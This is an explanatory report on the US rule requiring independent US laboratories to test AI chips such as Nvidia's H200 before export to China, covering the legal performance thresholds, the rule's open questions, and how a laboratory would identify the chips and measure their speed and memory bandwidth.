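# Pre-shipment testing of export-controlled AI chips by independent laboratories

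## What is pre-shipment testing of AI chips, and which limits would it check?

In pre-shipment testing of AI chips, a laboratory independent of the seller examines the chips before they leave the exporting country to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter has declared. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has made such a test a condition for weighing applications to sell certain AI chips to China. Otherwise, it presumes that it will refuse them. These chips include Nvidia's H200, the best known, and AMD's MI325X.

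An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work of training and running AI models. Multiplying two large matrices means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total, an enormous number of times. An accelerator contains thousands of units that do this in parallel. These units sit idle when memory can't supply numbers fast enough, and the largest models need many chips that constantly exchange partial results. For this reason, the US government has at different times limited computing speed, memory speed and the speed of the links between chips.

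An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls. It keeps a numbered list of controlled goods, with AI chips under number 3A090. Exporters need a licence to send listed goods to some destinations, and their chances of getting one depend on the review policy. BIS either starts by assuming it will refuse the application, which is called a presumption of denial, or judges each application on its merits, which is called case-by-case review.

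The official reasons for limiting sales to China are mainly military. In its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) added cyber-espionage and disinformation to the list. (Under an executive order, that rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", so "SI semiconductors" in recent US documents are AI chips.) The limits also have a competitive motive. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described the ban on the most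 advanced chips as an effort to keep an edge over China in AI.

### The controlled quantities

The main legal measure of a chip's power is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it in a technical note to 3A090, which it reprinted in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

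MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (the step D = A × B + C described above) that a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry practice of counting the multiplication and the addition separately on datasheets. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. The formula includes it because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so the same hardware would otherwise score very differently in different number formats. With multiplications and additions counted separately, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's total varies by format, the highest counts. Many accelerators can also skip zeros in sparse matrices, which lets their makers advertise higher speeds, but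 TPP counts only dense matrices, in which the chip processes every entry.

These figures describe a chip's theoretical peak performance. BIS tells exporters to calculate MacTOPS at the "maximum value theoretically possible", which it assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature. (The printed text has "in annual or brochure", evidently a misprint for "a manual or brochure", the wording of an older US formula for computer speed.) The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the November rule, describes TPP as a figure derived from the manufacturer's performance claims.

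The definition of TPP therefore does not depend on any measurement. Real programs run below the theoretical peak, so a measured speed under the limit does not prove that the chip's TPP is under the limit. A measured speed above the published peak, however, would prove the published figure wrong. The BIS note refers to both the theoretical maximum and the manufacturer's claims, and it does not settle which prevails when a manufacturer publishes a lower figure than its hardware can reach.

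Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon that does the computing. Only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that carry processing circuits) made with the three-dimensional transistors of advanced manufacturing count towards the area. A limit on TPP alone would let through a small chip that packs in as much computing per square millimetre as a large one, and a buyer could make up the difference by purchasing more of them. In 3A090 the two quantities work together:

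| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. The National Law Review puts the H200's TPP at 15,832, more than three times the threshold in a.1.

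The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which introduced the laboratory test, adds three more quantities. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate, in gigabytes per second, at which the chip exchanges data with its DRAM, the working memory that holds a model's numbers while the chip computes. It covers both memory in the same package as the processor, such as the stacked high-bandwidth memory on an H200, and memory chips mounted separately. Interconnect bandwidth is the combined two-way data rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, including the bus to the host computer but excluding traffic to other circuits in the same package. An exporter that does not count a connection to DRAM as interconnect bandwidth must count it as DRAM bandwidth, wherever the memory sits. Co-packaged DRAM capacity is the amount of memory inside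 the package. The bureau does not define this quantity, though its meaning seems clear.

Only two of the four figures that the 2026 rule lists for the laboratory have a fixed ceiling. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For interconnect bandwidth and co-packaged capacity, the laboratory confirms only that the chip does not exceed the values in the exporter's application. Performance density is not one of the four figures.

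The H200 is about a quarter below the TPP limit of 21,000, while Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is far above it. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 in the National Law Review's table, is only 0.4 per cent below it, so a test with a one per cent error could not show whether the chip was under the limit.

### How the limits moved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first limited exports of AI chips as a class in October 2022. Its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) described two sets of controls, one on advanced chips and supercomputers and the other on chipmaking equipment. The original test for a chip covered both its computing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so an obvious way to avoid the controls was to slow the links without reducing the computing power.

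A year later BIS rewrote the test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a legal summary, reported that performance density had replaced interconnect speed as the parameter, and that exporters would have to notify the government before exporting some chips in a "gray zone" below the new line. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a trade-law bulletin, gave the purpose as closing loopholes and the effective date as 17 November 2023. BIS also changed 3A090 to make the calculations easier, though it disagreed with a commenter who had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule.

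Nvidia then developed the H20 for the Chinese market, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025). In April 2025 the government restricted that chip too, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. On 9 April it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to the company statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). The stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Memory bandwidth, which TPP ignores, thus became a reason to restrict a chip, but the limit was set by comparison with the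 H20 rather than by a published number.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributed the reversal to a concern in Washington that bans were speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry, particularly Huawei. On that view, selling a chip one generation behind the best would slow the Chinese effort while the newest designs stayed out of reach. The chips were to pass through US territory, where they would be inspected and the government would collect a 25% duty. When the formal rule appeared in January, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a related argument in the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026), that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would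 strengthen American technology.

The January rule did not change the thresholds in 3A090. An H200 still needs a licence for China, but BIS now reviews the application under a different policy. In November 2026 BIS also began adding up TPP across whole data centres. An exporter now needs a licence for chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H200s are enough to exceed that limit. An error in the TPP figure for a single chip would also carry over into these totals.

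### From the exporter's own figures to an outside check

Until 2026, exporters themselves compared their engineering data with the thresholds, chose the control number, and applied for a licence if that number required one. Chip makers publish figures to help their customers do the same. AMD (2026) provides export compliance metrics for its EPYC server processors, but warns that the information may contain technical inaccuracies and may become out of date because of firmware changes, among other things.

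BIS was already wary of unsupported claims about chips that factories make and package for other companies. Under rules from January 2025, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090. It can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other attestation from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or with evidence that the finished chip has few enough transistors (fewer than 30 billion in the basic case). The November 2026 rule closed the transistor-count route for designers from some countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). These controls vet the company that vouches for a chip but do not require anyone to test the chip itself.

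The laboratory test adds that step, and how much this helps depends on how far the manufacturer's figures can be trusted. BIS takes the highest claimed performance as the true value, which works when a company sells a chip worldwide and has every reason to advertise high performance. It fails for a chip designed only for China, because a low official figure is needed to make the sale possible and few outsiders ever handle the product. The January 2026 rule, however, covers only chips already on sale in the United States, where buyers would soon notice if an H200 performed much better than its datasheet states. Testing these chips is therefore unlikely to reveal much about their design, but it can show whether the chips in a particular shipment match it.

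### Type, batch and unit tests

Laboratories distinguish tests by how many items they examine. In a type test, the laboratory examines one example of a model and applies the result to every later copy. This is cheap and can expose a wrong datasheet, but it cannot detect a maker that changes the product after the test or ships something else under the same name. In a batch test, the laboratory samples each consignment, so it may detect changes between shipments. A unit test covers every item, so its cost grows with the size of the order, but it is the only one of the three that would reliably find one odd chip among thousands.

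BIS chose the batch test, which requires a laboratory to review every shipment but lets it do so using a representative sample that it selects itself. BIS also guards against changes to a model by making the applicant explain any difference between the chip's present specifications and those at its launch or in earlier shipments.

All three kinds of test examine the chips. Under the 2026 rule, the exporter and the government are responsible for checking the buyer. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for a military user, describe the physical security at the receiving site, and obtain the customer's procedures for screening remote users, along with a list of those users in China and seven other places. A chip that matches its specification can still go to the wrong user. US authorities suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips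 to China, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. Whether those chips performed as described is irrelevant to that suspicion. Officials can investigate it only by tracing the chips, for instance through end-use checks of who holds them and for what purpose.

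## What does the US rule of January 2026 ask of the laboratory?

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the testing requirement in the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for exporting commercial goods with possible military uses. Supplement no. 2 to part 748 of these regulations lists the extra information that applicants must give for particular kinds of goods, such as chemicals, robots and machine tools. The testing requirement is in paragraph (dd) of the supplement, which covers AI chips.

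The paragraph is addressed to exporters. The exporter hires the laboratory, receives its certificate and forwards it. The laboratory does not register with BIS or report to it. BIS issued the paragraph as a final rule without first publishing a draft for comment, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows, so laboratories and chip makers had no formal opportunity to ask how the test should work.

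### From the application to the shipment

Only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export from the country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, which contains the general rules of part 748. For case-by-case review, the applicant must declare five technical figures for the chip:

| Declared figure | Fixed limit | On the laboratory's list |
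|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | below 21,000 | yes |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | below 6,500 GB/s | yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | none | yes |
| Co-packaged DRAM capacity | none | yes |
| Peak power consumption at maximum TPP | none | no |

The laboratory's list omits power consumption, although it is probably the easiest of the five to measure. BIS introduces the list with the word "including", so it is not exhaustive, and a cautious laboratory would measure power as well.

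BIS also uses the five declared figures to identify the product. It caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of the total TPP that the exporter has shipped to US customers in the same product. A version with slower memory, built only for China, would presumably count as a different product with no US sales, so its cap would be zero. BIS states in the summary of the rule that only chips on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualify, but it left that condition out of the regulatory text. The cap has much of the same effect, though it would not exclude a chip that went on sale in the United States later. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters may count the cap in units or in computing power. Both methods give the same ratio for a single model with a fixed TPP.

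The applicant then confirms that a qualified laboratory will review every shipment before export. The applicant chooses the laboratory, and the paragraph includes no step for BIS to approve the choice. The exporter only has to give BIS the laboratory's name and US address before the chips leave.

The laboratory may test the chips after BIS has made its licensing decision. BIS accepts either the certification itself or a commitment to submit it before export, so officials can judge an application on the exporter's declared figures. A test done after a license is granted can still stop the shipment.

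After the review, the laboratory gives the exporter a certificate confirming that the application accurately describes the chip's capabilities and functions. The exporter files the certificate through SNAP-R, the bureau's online licensing system, before export. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year and described the extra paperwork for reporting laboratory results as minimal. It did not estimate the cost of the testing itself.

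Besides requiring the certificate, BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the exporter's certifications, by any method it considers appropriate. It may also disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, for example by writing to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. Every exporter working with that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has chosen another. The relevant paragraph of the rule provides for no hearing or appeal. It also leaves unclear whether certificates the laboratory has already issued remain valid, and what happens to chips that BIS has licensed but that are still in the United States. BIS could stop such a shipment under its general power to suspend or revoke licences.

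The paragraph's only sanction against a laboratory is disqualification. The exporter makes the certifications and answers for them, which is presumably why the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned of "certification risk" in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The firm expected BIS to grant licences, at least to exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

### Which laboratories qualify

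A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing in US customs territory. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country may control it. Group D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A US-based laboratory that belongs to a European testing group could therefore qualify.

The laboratory must not have an ownership or other financial stake in the exporter, the final recipient or any other party to the transaction. It may benefit from the export only through its testing fee. BIS thus allows the exporter to pay the laboratory, an arrangement whose effects researchers have studied in other industries.

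The binding text of the rule is narrower than the bureau's explanation of it. In the preamble, which is not part of the regulations, BIS states that testing laboratories must be free of any ties to manufacturers or suppliers. The binding text covers only the laboratory's stake in the parties and its benefit from the export. It does not expressly forbid an exporter from owning a share of the laboratory, though such a laboratory might well "otherwise benefit" from the sale. It also does not mention the chip's manufacturer, which may not be a party to the transaction when a distributor or server maker is the exporter. Nor does it rule out a laboratory that earns much of its income from other work for the same chip company. The preamble would help BIS argue for a stricter reading in all these cases, and the power to disqualify a laboratory for any reason makes the gap less serious in practice.

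The last qualification is the expertise to ensure that the exporter's statements about the chips, including the four listed figures, are accurate. BIS does not specify what equipment, staff or experience this requires.

### Why the chips must enter the United States

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia, so the direct route to a Chinese customer does not pass through the United States. US export controls can still apply to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. A shipment of such chips from Taiwan to China counts as a reexport or an export from abroad, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for both. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) points out. In August 2026 the chips still had to pass through US territory for inspection, according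 to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

The restriction to exports from the United States means that whole shipments must go there, not just the chips being tested. BIS allows sampling, so if the rule had only required testing in the United States, an exporter could have flown a few chips to an American laboratory and kept the rest in Taiwan.

BIS does not give a reason for the restriction. It helps verification, because the laboratory can draw its sample from the actual consignment and US officials can inspect the rest. It also exposes the chips to import duty. The day after BIS released the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced AI chips that are not for the US technology supply chain (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified*, 2026). *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (*The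 Computer & Internet Lawyer*, 2026) concluded that the tariff would presumably apply to chips entering for the laboratory test.

The phrase "customs territory" supports the same conclusion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, US export regulations already apply to goods passing through the country and to goods in a foreign trade zone, a site where importers can store or process goods without paying duty. For duty purposes, however, these zones are outside the customs territory, so a laboratory in one would probably not meet the requirement, although it could examine the chips just as well.

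### What the text leaves open

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names no test method. For machine tools, by contrast, its *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, the supplement that contains paragraph (dd), requires applicants to describe how they measured positioning accuracy. The lack of a method matters most for TPP, because TPP is a theoretical peak. A laboratory could time large matrix multiplications on the chips, or it could establish that the chips are genuine H200s and then check the arithmetic behind the datasheet. Paragraph (dd) refers to "testing" that must take place in the United States, so BIS evidently expected some physical examination, but two laboratories could do very different amounts of work and issue equally valid certificates.

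The standard for passing is also uncertain. In the qualifications, BIS expects the laboratory to be able to confirm that the four figures are "at or below" those in the application, but the certificate must confirm that the described capabilities are "accurate". A chip that runs ten per cent slower than declared would pass under the first wording but arguably fail under the second. The first wording also gives exporters a reason to declare high figures, which are easier to stay under. The fixed limits on TPP and memory bandwidth restrict this, and BIS can compare any declared figure with the public datasheet.

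Neither wording includes a tolerance. If an exporter declares a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and the laboratory's method is accurate to one per cent, the laboratory cannot distinguish a chip at that level from one at 15,990. It would have to decide for itself whether a reading slightly above the declared figure was a failure or a measurement error.

The rule is also unclear about sampling. In the binding text, the exporter confirms that a laboratory will review "every shipment", while only the preamble permits testing a sample. The two are compatible if reviewing a shipment means reviewing a sample from it. But BIS does not define a batch or set a sample size, and the chance of catching a few odd chips depends on the sample size. The phrase "a representative sampling of a batch of semiconductors chosen by the lab" is ambiguous, because the laboratory might be choosing the chips or the batch.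 The more natural reading is that it chooses the chips, which also makes the test harder to manipulate. That requirement is important enough that it would be safer in the regulation itself.

BIS also does not require the certificate to identify individual chips. For certain firearms that enter the United States temporarily, the same supplement requires the importer to give customs officers a list with serial numbers, which the exporter must present again when the guns leave. Paragraph (dd) has no such requirement for chips, and no rule on sealing or storing them between testing and shipment. A certificate could therefore be correct for the chips tested without proving that the same chips were shipped.

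The supplement also requires an applicant that wants to export the electronic controller of a machine tool to state whether anyone has downgraded the device and whether it can be upgraded later. An applicant for AI chips must explain changes to the specifications, which should reveal an official downgrade, but need not state whether the change is reversible.

BIS does not require accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests. By contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency that regulates toys and other household products, says its laboratories must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The accrediting body must belong to a mutual recognition arrangement. The CPSC's *Final Rule* (2013) also provides for a public list of accepted laboratories and sets procedures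 for taking action against them. BIS chose wide discretion instead, which let it start quickly when no standard test for the legal quantities was in place. However, exporters cannot know in advance which laboratories BIS will continue to accept.

Perhaps the most important omission concerns failed tests. A failure blocks the export for the time being, because the exporter may not ship without a certificate. But the paragraph does not prevent the exporter from replacing the failed chips, asking for a second sample or hiring another laboratory. It also requires the exporter to send BIS only the certificate that confirms the figures, and it does not require the laboratory to report a failure. BIS can fall back on a general rule in part 764 of the regulations, which covers violations. Under that rule, statements made to BIS remain in effect, and whoever made them must report a change in any material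 fact. An exporter that learned that its declared TPP was wrong would have to correct it. It is much less clear whether one defective chip in a sample counts as a material fact.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the test as verifying a product's "performance and security", but the rule contains no security test. The rule's phrase "technical capabilities and functions" might stretch to a search for hidden functions, but every example that BIS gives is a performance figure, and a press release does not add legal duties. The press release's wording may loosely combine the chip test with the separate conditions on the buyer's security. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler mentioned only performance when he testified to Congress on 14 July 2026. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *엔비디아 H200 중국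 출하 시작* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, has him saying that the requirements included whether the chips actually performed to their specifications. A laboratory that confirms the declared figures and does no security testing therefore appears to meet the rule.

BIS may have settled some of these points privately. It can attach conditions to individual licences, and information about licence applications stays confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the head of BIS approves its release. Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that a small number of H200s had gone to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). If the exporter followed the rule, at least one laboratory had by then chosen a method and a sample size and issued a certificate.

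### Changes since January 2026

Paragraph (dd) had the same wording on 26 August 2026 as in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on AI chips on 31 May, but the guidance covered who needs a licence. Companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent need one even when they receive the chips in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explained. The laboratory test does not help exporters with such sales, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China.

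A larger revision took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reported. It amends ten parts of the regulations, including part 748. However, the laboratory test does not appear in the bureau's summary of the rule, in its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), or in the list of significant changes in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Part 748 was probably amended because the November rule withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on the weights of AI models, and part 748 contained a procedure for classifying models under those controls. The new rule is 132 pages long by the National Law Review's count, so it could still contain a small amendment to the test that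 the summaries omit. BIS is accepting comments for 60 days after publication, but only on the rule's revisions and additions.

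## How can a laboratory measure what an AI chip can do?

A laboratory can test a chip such as the H200 with tools that researchers already use to study AI chips. It would identify the product, mount it on a board that can power and cool it, run short programs, and compare the measured speeds with the exporter's declared figures. Most of this is routine, but the comparison is harder because the law limits the chip's maximum possible speed, which may be higher than the speed measured on the test bench.

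### Identifying the chip

The technician would first check the maker's part number, serial number and date code marked on the module. Counterfeiters can copy these markings, so the technician would then switch the chip on and read the details it reports to the host computer. These include a device number, the version of the firmware (the chip's built-in control software), the memory size and the clock limits. On Nvidia chips, the command-line tool nvidia-smi displays them.

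Anyone who can change the firmware could also change these details, so a careful laboratory would look for physical evidence too. An X-ray image shows the pieces of silicon, called dies, inside a package without opening it. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes Nvidia's B200 as two processor dies with eight stacks of memory. The H200 has a single processor die, so an X-ray would reveal a B200 in an H200's housing. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four base dies, according to *FinGraV* (2024). Opening the package and photographing the silicon gives stronger evidence but destroys the chip. Both methods need a genuine chip for comparison.

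Memory timings can also help identify a chip, and a false label or device number would not change them. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) timed reads from progressively larger blocks of data on three Nvidia chips. The delay jumps whenever the block outgrows one of the chip's caches, small, fast stores of recently used data. On the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, the delay jumped at about half and all of the 50 MB second-level cache. On the older A100, it jumped at half and all of 40 MB.

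Computing tests can't distinguish closely related chips, however. The H100 and H200 have the same peak computing figures but different memory, according to *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026). The memory clock is 1,593 MHz on the H100s in that study and 3,201 MHz on the H200s. AMD likewise describes the MI300X, the MI325X and the MI300A (which combines a graphics processor with ordinary processor cores) as variants of one design. The laboratory has to test memory as well to tell these products apart.

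### Setting up the test

Data-centre chips mostly come as modules for special boards. AMD's MI325X fits a baseboard that holds up to eight of them, with direct links between every pair, according to AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance*. The company says the chip also fits existing MI300X platforms, so a laboratory that already owns one could reuse it. Eight H200s can draw 5.6 kilowatts and eight MI325Xs can draw 8 kilowatts. The cooling system has to remove all of that heat, because an overheated chip lowers its clock speed and performs below its capability in tests.

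The technician then installs the maker's driver and mathematical libraries, records their versions, and checks for a power cap, which data-centre operators often set to save energy. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the H200's memory slowed down at caps of 300 watts and below, so a cap left over from earlier work would spoil the result. They ran each small test for at least ten minutes to let the chips reach a steady state, and repeated it 50 times on each of 16 chips.

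### Calculating TPP from the makers' figures

The laboratory can work out the expected total processing performance (TPP) before it measures anything. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit rating gives the same result. At 64 bits the H200 performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288. A laboratory should still test several formats, because a new chip may be unusually fast in one of them. It must also use the dense rating. AMD's MI300A, for example, has a peak of 1,961 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, but 3,922 trillion for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

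The MI325X needs more care because it is so close to the limit of 21,000. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* started from a rounded figure of 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations and arrived at 20,800. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* lists 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations, which gives 20,920. The design of the chip provides a more exact figure. It has 304 compute units, each of which performs 4,096 8-bit operations per clock cycle, and its clock peaks at 2,100 MHz:

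304 × 4,096 × 2.1 billion = 2,614.9 trillion operations per second, so TPP = 20,919.

That is 81 points below the limit. The chip would exceed it if its peak clock rose from 2,100 to 2,109 MHz, or if it had two more active compute units at the same clock.

### Measuring computing speed

The usual test is to time the multiplication of two large matrices. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K operations, so multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes about 1.1 trillion. An H200 running at its rated speed would finish in 0.56 milliseconds. The test program runs the multiplication a few dozen times to warm up the chip, then times many more runs and divides the total number of operations by the total time to get the chip's speed.

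*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in December 2024, reports such tests of the H200 and AMD's MI300X. The tests used matrices of random numbers, in shapes taken from the training of Meta's Llama 70B model, and each result is the median of 200 runs. The H200 reached about 1,280 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 65 per cent of its rating, and about 720 trillion in a 16-bit format, or 73 per cent. The MI300X, which has the same computing hardware as the MI325X, reached about 990 trillion at 8 bits, or 38 per cent of its rating. The H200 was therefore faster at 8 bits, although the MI300X's legal TPP is about a third higher.

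These tests use the maker's library, a set of ready-made routines that split up the matrices and move the pieces around. Researchers can get closer to the peak with a microbenchmark, a tiny program that repeats one matrix instruction and keeps the numbers inside the processor so that memory can't slow it down. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports both kinds of test on the MI300A. The best library result was 55 per cent of the chip's rated 8-bit speed, and the best microbenchmark result was 81 per cent.

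| Chip and 8-bit test | Rated speed (trillion per second) | Measured | Share of rating | TPP equivalent of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, library (Patel and colleagues) | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% | 10,240 |
| MI300X, library (Patel and colleagues) | 2,615 | 990 | 38% | 7,920 |
| MI300A, library (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran) | 1,961 | 1,080 | 55% | 8,640 |
| MI300A, single instructions (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran) | 1,961 | 1,596 | 81% | 12,768 |
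| H800 card, single instructions, random data (Luo and colleagues) | 1,513 | 1,239 | 82% | 9,912 |
| H800 card, single instructions, zeros (Luo and colleagues) | 1,513 | 1,512 | 99.9% | 12,096 |
| B200, single instructions (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran) | 4,500 | 3,851 | 86% | 30,805 |

The two H800 rows differ only in the numbers the chip multiplied. With random numbers, more transistors switch at each step than with zeros, so the chip uses more power. The card hit its limit of 350 watts and lowered its clock to 1,320 MHz. With zeros, it stayed below 200 watts and ran at 1,620 MHz. The chip carried out every operation in both cases, so both runs count as dense. On the MI300A, zeros raised the speed of library multiplication by up to 44.5 per cent.

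The measured speed also depends on the program. On the MI300A, the library reached only 160 trillion 8-bit operations per second with matrices of 1,024 rows, against 1,050 trillion with 8,192. Patel and colleagues criticise a popular benchmark for reporting the fastest run instead of the median and for leaving data in the cache between runs. Their objection makes sense for a buyer who wants to know how a chip will perform in ordinary use, but the fastest run is more useful for an export limit. A laboratory should therefore choose zeros, large matrices and the quickest routine it can find.

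Published measurements can also be wrong by large factors. The B200 study gives the H200 a speed of 3,027 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would mean a TPP of about 24,200, well over the limit. That speed is almost exactly twice the dense peak of the H800 card that Luo and colleagues tested, so it is probably a sparse rate. For the B200 itself, one table in the paper lists 1,925 trillion 8-bit operations per second and another lists 3,851 trillion. The second figure could be twice the first because one table counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation and the other counts them as two. The paper also reports 3,851 trillion as 96 per cent of a peak that the researchers calculated themselves, but it is 86 per cent of the 4,500 trillion implied by the B200's TPP of 36,000. A certificate that gives only a share of peak is therefore hard to interpret without the peak and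 the counting rule.

### What a reading of 90 per cent proves

Suppose a laboratory measures 1,781 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a chip that the exporter has declared as an H200. That is 90 per cent of the H200's rated speed and gives a TPP of about 14,250. The measurement shows that the chip's TPP is at least 14,250, but the rule depends on whether it is at most 15,832 and whether it is under 21,000. If the chip ran at 65 per cent of its peak, as the H200 did in tests by Patel and colleagues, its true TPP would be about 22,000. The measurement alone therefore cannot distinguish a genuine H200 in a very good test from a forbidden chip in an ordinary one.

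To find an upper limit on the chip's performance, the laboratory has to multiply the operations each unit can perform per clock cycle by the number of units and the highest clock speed, as in the MI325X calculation above.

A laboratory can measure the first of these very precisely. In the MI300A study, each thread of the test program read the chip's cycle counter and a second counter that ticks at a constant rate, before and after the loop. This showed how many cycles each instruction took and how fast the clock was running. After adjusting for clock speed, the results matched AMD's rated speeds to within 0.02 per cent. The 19 per cent shortfall in the table arose because the clock ran below its peak speed. The H800 results fit the same pattern, since the chip performed about 935,000 8-bit operations per cycle with both zeros and random numbers.

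The driver reports the number of units, and a laboratory can check it by running a program that keeps every unit busy. This count would miss any units that have been switched off. The highest clock is harder to establish because the maker may quote more than one. Luo and colleagues list a maximum of 1,755 MHz for the H800 card, but its rated speed corresponds to 1,620 MHz, the figure in Nvidia's technical paper. In one test with 8-bit integers and zeros, the card ran at 1,755 MHz and reached 1,534 trillion operations per second, 1.4 per cent above its rated peak. At that clock, its theoretical TPP would be about 13,100, rather than the 12,104 implied by its rating.

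BIS does not specify which figure a laboratory should use. The choice won't affect whether the H200 is under 21,000 TPP, because reaching that figure would take a clock speed a third higher than the one used for its rating. But it could affect whether the chip is "at or below" the declared TPP of 15,832. An exporter could avoid this problem by declaring the TPP at the highest clock speed the firmware allows.

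### Memory bandwidth and capacity

To measure memory bandwidth, a program copies or adds up lists of numbers too long to fit in the chip's caches, so every number has to come from the main memory. Most such programs are based on STREAM, a benchmark for ordinary processors. Dell Technologies' *Microbenchmarking*, a guide for users of AMD chips, recommends BabelStream, a version for graphics processors. Ujeniya and colleagues used a similar tool, TheBandwidthBenchmark, with 80 gigabytes of data, although they note that just over 4 gigabytes would have been enough.

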